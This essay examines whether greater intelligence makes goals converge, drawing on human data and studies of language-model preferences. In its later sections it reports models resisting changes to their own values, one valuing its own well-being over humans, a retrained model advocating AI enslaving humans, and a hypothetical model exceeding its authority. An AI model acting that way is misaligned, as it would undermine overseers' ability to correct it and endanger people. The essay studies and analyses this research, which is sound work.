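A 3% fall in the spread of goals is very hard to detect. The study of 677 gifted people and 677 others would have about a one in eight chance of detecting it. For a four in five chance, researchers would need about 8,600 people in each group. Since only one person in 740 is at +3 standard deviations or above, they would have to test more than six million people to fill the gifted group. If a quarter of the variation in answers came from people's moods or from misread questions, the 3% fall would show up as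 a fall of about 2.2%, which would be even harder to detect. If researchers did find a fall, they would still have to show that it came from intelligence rather than schooling.

The figure for +100 also assumes that the unit is still meaningful that far above the average. An IQ test ranks people against others of their age. On that scale, +100 standard deviations is an IQ of 1,600, which we would expect in one of every 10²¹⁷⁴ people. That rarity doesn't measure how much better such a person would plan.

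Different units would also give different predictions from the same human data. A machine might score +20 on one reasonable scale and +200 on another. The first score implies that agents like it keep 82% of the human spread, and the second implies 13%.

A scale that did not refer to humans would avoid this. One candidate is the average reward an agent would earn across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The idealised agent AIXI would score highest by construction. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that AIXI's performance depends on its universal Turing machine, which is roughly the programming language it uses to measure how simple an explanation is. In a badly chosen language, the simplest explanation might be that any movement brings endless punishment. AIXI would then never move, so it would never discover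 that the explanation was wrong.

The paper concludes that intelligence is inseparable from embodiment and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore false. This doesn't follow, because intelligence could depend on the machinery that runs it without being linked to goals. But the dependence on a language does make it hard to say how many units above humans a threshold lies.

### Humanity's place on the scale

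Although humans are the most intelligent species we know of, Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that role because we got there first.

The reasoning depends on brains evolving over hundreds of thousands of years, while technology can go from ploughs to computers in about ten thousand. The first species to become just clever enough to develop technology will therefore have computers long before evolution can make it much cleverer. Our brains also have limits that a machine would not share. They run on about 20 watts, had to fit through a birth canal, and send signals at no more than about 100 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast.

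Humans are probably not far above the minimum intelligence needed for farming. One objection is that people with brains the size of ours lived for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so they may have been intelligent enough all along and lacked only a stable climate or a larger population. But that period is short compared with the six million years or more since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

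The minimum intelligence needed for technology suggests that there is a lot of room above us, which bears on whether a threshold is near or far, though it isn't direct evidence of where goals converge. On a hypothetical scale of 1,000 steps with the cleverest humans at step 60, a threshold that is equally likely to be at any higher step has about a 1% chance of lying within the next ten. Someone could reject the assumption that all steps are equally likely by arguing that creatures who already write books about ethics must be close. Either way, a low place for humans doesn't make it more likely that a threshold exists.

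### A small sample of related minds

Eight billion people may be a very small sample of possible minds. They share recent ancestors, a basic brain structure, a long childhood, and a need for food and company. Bostrom's thesis covers possible artificial intellects, which might share none of these traits.

Studying more people does not solve the problem. Suppose half the variation among possible minds is between kinds of mind, such as humans and some alien species, and half is between individuals of the same kind. The average of eight billion humans would then estimate the average possible mind no better than the average of two minds picked at random from different kinds.

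Humans also pressure one another to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to aim at the best possible future, gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. The United States government pressed the Church to abandon the practice, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but they can hardly be said to have reached that view independently of other Americans.

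But the objection weakens evidence for convergence more than evidence against it. Agreement among humans could come from what they share, while their disagreement occurs in spite of it. Darwin and Ishii had almost identical genes and wanted very different things. Equally intelligent minds with no common ancestry would presumably differ even more, since relatives usually resemble one another more than strangers do. Human disagreement is therefore a good reason to doubt that minds of human intelligence converge, though not to doubt that much more intelligent minds do.

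Humans may still be representative of evolved creatures in general. If evolution ties intelligence to values, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues, a relation between the two in humans might also hold for those on other planets, though not necessarily for machines.

### If humans can already find moral truths

People who expect convergence above a high threshold often think that very intelligent minds would discover what is truly worth wanting. This raises the question of whether humans can discover it too.

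If we already know some moral truths and can revise our goals to fit them, then whatever would make superior minds converge is already at work in us. It should work better in more intelligent people, so their goals should be closer together. People who propose a high threshold want to avoid predicting this gradual narrowing. If we cannot find moral truths, we are in a poor position to say what superior minds would value, or whether they would all value the same thing. We also could not treat human experience, such as the abolition of slavery, as evidence of moral discovery, although the hope of convergence usually rests on it.

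Müller and Cannon are confident that humans can revise their goals, and they think that even a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and change it. They argue that anyone who denies that a superintelligence would do the same must hold that it could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never change them as a result, or would not act on the change. They find all four implausible because humans sometimes do reflect, change their goals and act accordingly. They do not claim that this leads to agreement, but anyone who adds that claim should expect some agreement among the humans who reflect best.

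The best reply is that humans are too weak at philosophical reasoning for their differences in ability to show whether goals converge. Forethought quotes Bostrom, who compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs that can only just walk on their hind legs. On this view, a person who reasons slightly better than others could still be far below the level at which goals would converge.

A gradual improvement in reasoning could produce sudden agreement. Suppose it takes 20 steps of reasoning to work out what is worth wanting, and a mistake at any step leads to a wrong answer. An average person who gets each step right 70% of the time will reach the truth about once in 1,250 attempts. The most able people, at 80%, will reach it about once in 87. A mind that gets each step right 99% of the time will reach it in 82% of attempts. If people make their mistakes in different places, a survey of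 the most able humans would find nearly 99% of them scattered among wrong answers, while most minds with 99% accuracy at each step would agree.

This also helps with the worry that we are too limited to say anything about superior minds. Most people don't know the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi, but they can be sure good calculators would agree on it. Similarly, we might have reason to expect superior minds to agree without knowing what they would agree on.

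However, the calculators agree because they all start from the same definition of pi. If agents start from different moral premises, making fewer mistakes will make each more likely to reach the conclusion that follows from its own premises. Smith's two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, disagree without either making a mistake that anyone could identify.

Forethought suggests that more reflection could even make people's moral views diverge. Two people who set out from the same spot in directions ten degrees apart will be under two metres apart after walking ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, Forethought thinks people may agree now only because they have done so little moral reflection.

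For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. But given enough technology, the first might want to turn life into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which would appall the second. Even two people who both became utilitarians concerned only with pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences contain the most of it. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought sees no reason to expect them to agree.

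If there is an objective moral truth, Forethought expects that most people would find it strange and might not want to act on it. If moral beliefs motivate people, some might avoid learning the truth so that they don't come to want to act on it, just as a paperclip maximiser would refuse an upgrade that it expected to make it moral.

### Many agents below the threshold

An agent that refused to cross the threshold could still become more capable by copying itself. In a footnote addressed to people who believe in a threshold, Armstrong suggests building a society of AIs that are all below it. If they were closely linked, he says, one could call them a superorganism, and people could give it any goal and it would still be highly intelligent.

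Suppose the threshold is at level 100, and engineers build a million AIs at level 99 that all want paperclips. Some design factories, some study the price of steel, and others check the rest for errors. None crosses the threshold, so none loses its goal. Yet together they can achieve far more than any one of them could alone, just as the roughly 400,000 people who worked on the Apollo programme achieved a Moon landing that no single engineer could have. The group is highly intelligent if judged by what it can achieve.

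One reply is that the group is itself an agent above the threshold, so its goal should change too. But a group can act only through its members, and none of them is intelligent enough for its own goal to change. The AIs might still work out the moral truth together, as mathematicians did when they classified the finite simple groups in a proof of more than 10,000 pages that hardly anyone has read in full. Each AI could then learn the answer without understanding why it was true, and would have no more reason to act on it than on any other fact unrelated to paperclips. A defender of the threshold has to explain how an insight that none of the AIs has grasped could change what all of them want.

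A more promising reply is that some tasks do not divide well. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. An agent above the threshold might likewise have insights that no number of weaker agents could reach together. The group would then be highly capable but less capable than that agent.

This reply is weak if the threshold lies just above human intelligence. An agent slightly above the threshold would be only slightly more capable than one slightly below it, and a million of the weaker agents would probably achieve more than one of the stronger. The reply is stronger if the threshold lies far above human intelligence, but then a single agent below it could be vastly more intelligent than any person and still have almost any goal.

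Human organisations are already a version of the superorganism. A government or a large company can do far more than any of its members, and organisations have pursued goals as different as conquest, profit, converting foreigners and eradicating smallpox. Someone who thinks the threshold is just above the cleverest individual has to explain why these much more capable agents have not crossed it. The natural answer is that the threshold concerns how much a single mind can understand rather than how much it can achieve. That may be right, but it gives up the claim that convergence comes from intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals.

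Armstrong's superorganism shows at most that great capability and an odd goal could occur together, which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, would call a very weak thesis. Superorganisms might still be rare, though less so if agents knew where the threshold was, since those that wanted to keep their goals would have a reason to stop increasing their intelligence below it and multiply.

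### What would make the claim testable

On its own, the claim that goals converge somewhere above the human level is compatible with anything humans do. A strict definition of fundamental disagreement can also keep human disagreement from counting against the claim. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan) defines fundamental moral disagreements as those that would persist among people who are rational, willing to change their views given new evidence, and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Hardly any two people have met those conditions on a serious moral question, so someone who believes in a high threshold can deny that any human disagreement is known to be fundamental. But they then cannot use human agreement as evidence of what fully informed minds would think.

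To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say where the threshold is. They could define it with a list of tasks, which avoids the trouble with IQ points. For instance, they might say that any agent able to run a profitable company alone and make original discoveries in ten different sciences will have one of a few final goals. If such an agent appeared and wanted only paperclips, the claim would be false.

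Defenders of a far threshold need not be certain where it lies. In the earlier example, the final probability was 0.47 for no convergence and 0.36 for a far threshold. If those were the only two possibilities, the far threshold would have a probability of about 43%. Suppose its defenders consider ten levels of ability equally likely. If agents pass the first five and their goals still vary as much as before, the probability falls to about 27%. If the defenders instead move the threshold up whenever an agent passes it, the probability never falls, but only because they never predicted anything.

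Naming the mechanism would also help, because it may have effects at lower levels of intelligence. In the 20-step model, for example, 34% of average people and 51% of the ablest should correctly answer a moral question that takes only three steps. Very able people should therefore agree more than others do about simple moral questions, even if they are just as divided about hard ones. Researchers could test this with short problems based on premises that all the participants accept. If the ablest people agreed no more than others, that would be evidence against the model. If they agreed more, that would show that they reason more reliably from shared premises, but not whether intelligence gives people the same premises.

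*A testable approach to AI value alignment*, another forum essay, argues that orthogonality does not rule out convergence when a goal describes a property that agents can discover, as health might be. A doctor who bleeds his patients and one who gives them antibiotics may both want them to be healthy, and should come to agree about treatment as they learn more. Researchers could give several AI systems different theories of such a property and the same evidence, and see whether their goals converge. But both doctors wanted their patients to be healthy from the start, so a harder test would begin with one agent that cares about health and another that cares only about paperclips.

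The most useful evidence would come from minds unrelated to ours. Forethought suggests that people who find moral realism confusing should ask instead whether aliens and AIs would converge with humans under the right conditions, or whether only beings with similar starting points would. Nobody can test this on aliens, and although engineers can build AI systems that differ in ability and training, most of those built so far learned from human writing.

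## Whether more capable AI models have more similar values

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, so they are poor evidence about alien minds. But researchers can test them in ways they can't test people, such as asking dozens of models the same question thousands of times, or retraining a copy of a model and comparing it with the original. The models also range in ability from barely following an instruction to outperforming nearly everyone at competition mathematics. If intelligence makes goals converge, stronger models should have more similar preferences than weaker ones, unless convergence begins only at a higher level of ability than today's models have. A model's preferences here are the options it tends to choose, whether or not it feels anything.

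### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Some models favour one letter when they have no clear preference, so the researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and a program picked the most informative ones to use.

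The researchers then gave each outcome a score. Because a model's answers vary, they treated the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The fitting program adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

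The scores mean little unless the choices are coherent. A model that prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse, and a horse to a kayak has no consistent ranking of the three. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted models by their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They compared pairs of models' lists of utilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose substantially from the weaker models to the stronger ones. The researchers also compared each model with the four nearest to it in exam results, and found that the spread of their utilities fell as the results improved. They chart both trends but don't summarize either as a single number. In the second comparison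 they measured narrowing directly, which nobody seems to have done for the final goals of gifted people.

The researchers call this utility convergence, and suggest that it happens mainly because large models learn from much of the same text. The models' preferences were not obviously the ones morality requires. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. On average, stronger models gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, and to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. Goal preservation predicts the second result, but giving such a future a low score is very different from resisting it.

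### Other reasons for the scores to converge

Some of the rise in similarity may come from stronger models answering more consistently. Suppose the stable preferences of any two models correlate at 0.8, but these preferences account for only half the variation in a weak model's scores and 90% of the variation in a strong model's. The scores of two weak models will then correlate at 0.4 and those of two strong models at 0.72, even though both pairs agree equally in their stable preferences. Researchers could correct for this by asking each model the same questions again and measuring how consistent its answers are.

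Stronger models also understand the questions better. Any model that knows what an asteroid impact would do, and cares even slightly about people, will prefer the parrot. A very weak model may not recognize that the impact would kill people. The two models then differ in their beliefs, like the advisers who disagreed about the chance of a war, and teaching the weak one some astronomy might make their answers agree.

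Many of the outcomes are also useful for almost any purpose, such as receiving $500,000 or ten terabytes of storage. Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models were better at valuing things as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good ending, for example 70% against 20%. The stronger the model, the more closely its scores for the starting points reflected where they were likely to lead. Two strong models with different final goals could therefore still agree on the value of money.

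### Sharper priorities in larger models

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show divergence. The researchers collected 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columnists or strangers online, and generated five replies to each. They had 681 people rate how closely some of these replies matched their own thoughts and fill in Schwartz's values questionnaire. A reply became a test item for benevolence, for example, if people who scored higher on benevolence tended to agree with it. The researchers then asked 44 models to rate the replies in the same way and, as is usual with this questionnaire, scored only each model's relative priorities among the values.

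Within a family of models from one developer, the larger models gave more uneven scores to Schwartz's ten values, while the small models scored all ten nearly the same. The larger models therefore differentiate more between values, but this doesn't show that they converge, because convergence depends on how much models differ from one another. The invented scores in the table show how models can differentiate more between values without becoming more similar to each other.

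| Model | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small A | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Small B | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Large A | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Large B | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Large C | −1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All three large models have much sharper priorities than the small ones. If the market contained only A and B, the models' values would converge as they grew, with the correlation between them rising from −0.5 to almost 1. If it contained only A and C, the large models would have nearly opposite values. In both cases, the larger models would have sharper priorities.

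Real models look more like A and B. Most of the 44 models prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction over power, achievement and tradition. Han and colleagues attribute this to developers training their models to follow instructions and behave safely. The flat scores of small models may not reflect their values at all, since a model that rates replies haphazardly will score near the average on every value.

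### Models that had to do what they chose

The models in *Utility Engineering* chose between hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models from ten providers on choices with real consequences, in which each model had to start work on the task it picked. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. In another, they chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy.

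As in the earlier research, stronger models had firmer preferences, and their choices among questions contained fewer cycles. The models also largely agreed on which kinds of question they preferred. Nearly all would rather explain a concept than recommend a product, and the median correlation between two models' rankings of the ten kinds of question was about 0.79. They agreed less when ranking nine sectors of professional work. Those correlations were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6, and for several pairs of models they were near zero or slightly negative, but a correlation based on only nine sectors is a rough measure.

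On professional work, both weak and strong models agreed more with models of similar ability than with those in the other group. The typical preferences therefore seem to have changed as ability rose. Erratic answers from weak models would not produce this pattern, because they would make weak models agree even less with each other than with strong ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak and strong models may have been trained differently, or that some preferences may appear only at higher levels of ability. Neither explanation implies that preferences became more alike, which would require strong models to agree with one another more than weak ones do.

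Agreement also depended on what the models were free to do. When the researchers let each model write 20 essays on any topic, another model classified 84% of the 400 essays as contemplative, and memory was the most common theme. When they gave the models a computer and free time, their choices differed more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

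Other recent research finds agreement that does not seem to depend on ability. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave 5,728 dilemmas from online advice forums to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three tended to choose exploration and personal growth over benevolence and connection with others. This may be compatible with the high priority that *Value Portrait* found for benevolence, since someone who advises a stranger to move to a new city for a better job may do so out of kindness.

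An earlier comparison suggested that models trained to reason at length are more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated it with four OpenAI models and several versions of the trolley problem, in which you can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. After the study removed misleading features of the prompts, all four models gave utilitarian answers, and the reasoning models did not stand out.

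### Do these choices reveal goals?

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's preferences stayed much the same when they reworded the question, translated it or embedded it in unrelated computer code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. They had five models compare 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script.

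The broad order of outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving a life, for example, always ranked above receiving money. But on average, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to its own values above preventing one death in any of six world regions, out of seven, but it did so for none of the seven in a news article or a Reddit post.

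Claude was the most capable of the five models and the most sensitive to context, while the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is not what we would expect if greater capability made models' goals more stable. A more capable model may be better at working out what a teacher or a Reddit reader expects, in which case its answers show what it thinks its audience expects.

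A preference should also make some difference to behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. These utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared the entries.

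The models' work for an outcome they ranked highly beat their work for one they ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They could have done better, because urging them to try hard produced the better piece 77% of the time. The sponsor did affect their work, which beat ordinary work only about 40% of the time when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

This weakens the claim that the fitted utilities are goals in any strong sense, but a preference may not affect performance. A surgeon who would rather save her friend than a stranger may operate equally well on both. How models are asked also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that answers to forced choices between two options depend heavily on how the question is framed. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' decisions described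 their later actions substantially better than the preferences they stated. So the evidence from models doing actual tasks, which shows less agreement among models, deserves more weight than the evidence from hypothetical choices.

### Changing a model's values without changing its ability

If values depended on intelligence, it should be hard to change one without changing the other. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. They added a penalty during training for changes to the model's internal workings on ordinary text. They say this preserved its performance, but they don't give scores on tests of ability from before and after the training.

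Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, produced a more dramatic change by retraining GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The retrained model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

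This shows that values can change while ability stays constant only if the training left the model's ability intact. The main results count only answers that another model judged coherent, which excludes gibberish but would not reveal a moderate loss of skill. In a control group, the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same code, but its answers to other questions stayed normal, so damage from learning bad code cannot fully explain the change in answers.

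Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, compared with 67% coherent answers from an earlier model trained on insecure code. A model can lose knowledge and still write coherent sentences, so a full test would also compare scores in mathematics, science and planning.

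OpenAI researchers also reported in 2025 that retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its good behaviour. Greater ability did not prevent misalignment, since Betley and colleagues found a strong form of it in GPT-4o and almost none in the smaller GPT-4o mini.

These experiments are good evidence that present levels of ability do not determine how a model behaves. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because most of them measured what models wrote in answer to questions, and even the retrained GPT-4o answered most questions normally. They also suggest that a model's traits tend to change together. Training on insecure code affected more than the model's coding, and seems to have moved it towards a kind of villain familiar from human writing.

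This matters for a 2026 argument that morality emerges in any agent that pursues a goal, and that this weakens the orthogonality thesis. Even a paperclip maximiser has to rank steel above gravel and decide whether a risky plan is worthwhile. According to the argument, such rankings are already a simple form of moral reasoning, and an agent with thousands of goals would have to weigh so many considerations that it would rarely do anything drastic. But a machine could rank people by the amount of iron in their blood without having any morality. Nor do many goals always prevent drastic action, since people have many goals and still start wars. The argument also includes the concession that the final goal can be arbitrary.

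A better argument for convergence is that current models usually act decently even though nobody wrote their morality into them line by line. But that decency probably came from training rather than capability if further training on a few thousand programming examples can undo it.

One model's failure is even weaker evidence about final goals. Suppose a developer shelved a new model because it kept exceeding its authority in internal tests. The model might have wanted power, been too eager to finish its task, or misunderstood the limits, and its behavior in the tests would look much the same in each case. Evidence from one model also cannot show whether models in general are becoming more alike.

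### Data, developers or intelligence

Shared training data could make stronger models more alike even if intelligence had no effect on values. Developers usually make models more capable partly by training them on more text. If two developers each use a random tenth of all available text, a tenth of the text each one uses will also be used by the other. If each uses nine tenths, the overlap will be nine tenths. Some developers also train their models on text that other companies' models wrote, which could pass on preferences directly.

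Developers' common aims could also make the values of more capable models more similar. Most developers want a helpful, harmless assistant that customers will pay for, and larger models may learn more thoroughly what their trainers reward. The most capable models also tend to be the newest, and developers may have copied one another's methods over time.

Some shared preferences are hard to explain as results of developers' aims. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as converting numbers into Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed this tendency more strongly, even though companies would like to sell AI that does tedious work. But human writing contains many complaints about boredom, so shared training data could explain the tendency.

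The training process might also favour certain goals. Training fails when rewards come too rarely, so a program learning to play Minecraft does much better if its trainers reward exploring and gathering resources as well as winning. Capable agents trained in this way may come to share a liking for exploration. That would link ability to goals, but a different training method might not produce the same link.

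An easy first test would use base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained as assistants. If their values became more similar with size as quickly as those of finished products do, developers' aims could not be the main cause of the trend. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because a base model continues whatever text it receives and may imitate an honest person in one answer and a swindler in the next.

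A better experiment would train new models on two collections of text. Both would contain the same science, mathematics and history, but the writers in one would admire obedience and tradition, while those in the other would admire independence and pleasure. Half the models from each collection would then learn to be kind and honest, and the other half to win negotiations by any means. With five sizes of model and three copies of each, this would take 60 models. The table shows how the similarity between two models should change as both become more capable.

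| Cause of similarity | Same text, different aims | Different text, same aims | Different text and aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common data | Rises | No change | No change |
| Common developer aims | No change | Rises | No change |
| Intelligence itself | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The last column matters most, because the models in those pairs share neither their training text nor their trainers' aims. The researchers would need to correct for erratic answers, test the models in several contexts and have them act on their choices. They would also have to include cruel and pointless options, so that a model with strange goals could reveal them. If similarity still rose in the last column, they should repeat the experiment with a different training method before attributing the rise to intelligence.

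Training 60 models as capable as today's best would be far too expensive, so the experiment could cover only fairly small ones. It might also be impossible to separate the facts in human writing from the values. For example, it would be hard to write a history of medicine that never implied that curing people is good. A model trained on writing without those values might also turn out less capable. If it did, even though the writing contained all the same facts, that would be some evidence for Heylighen's view that an agent needs certain values to think well.
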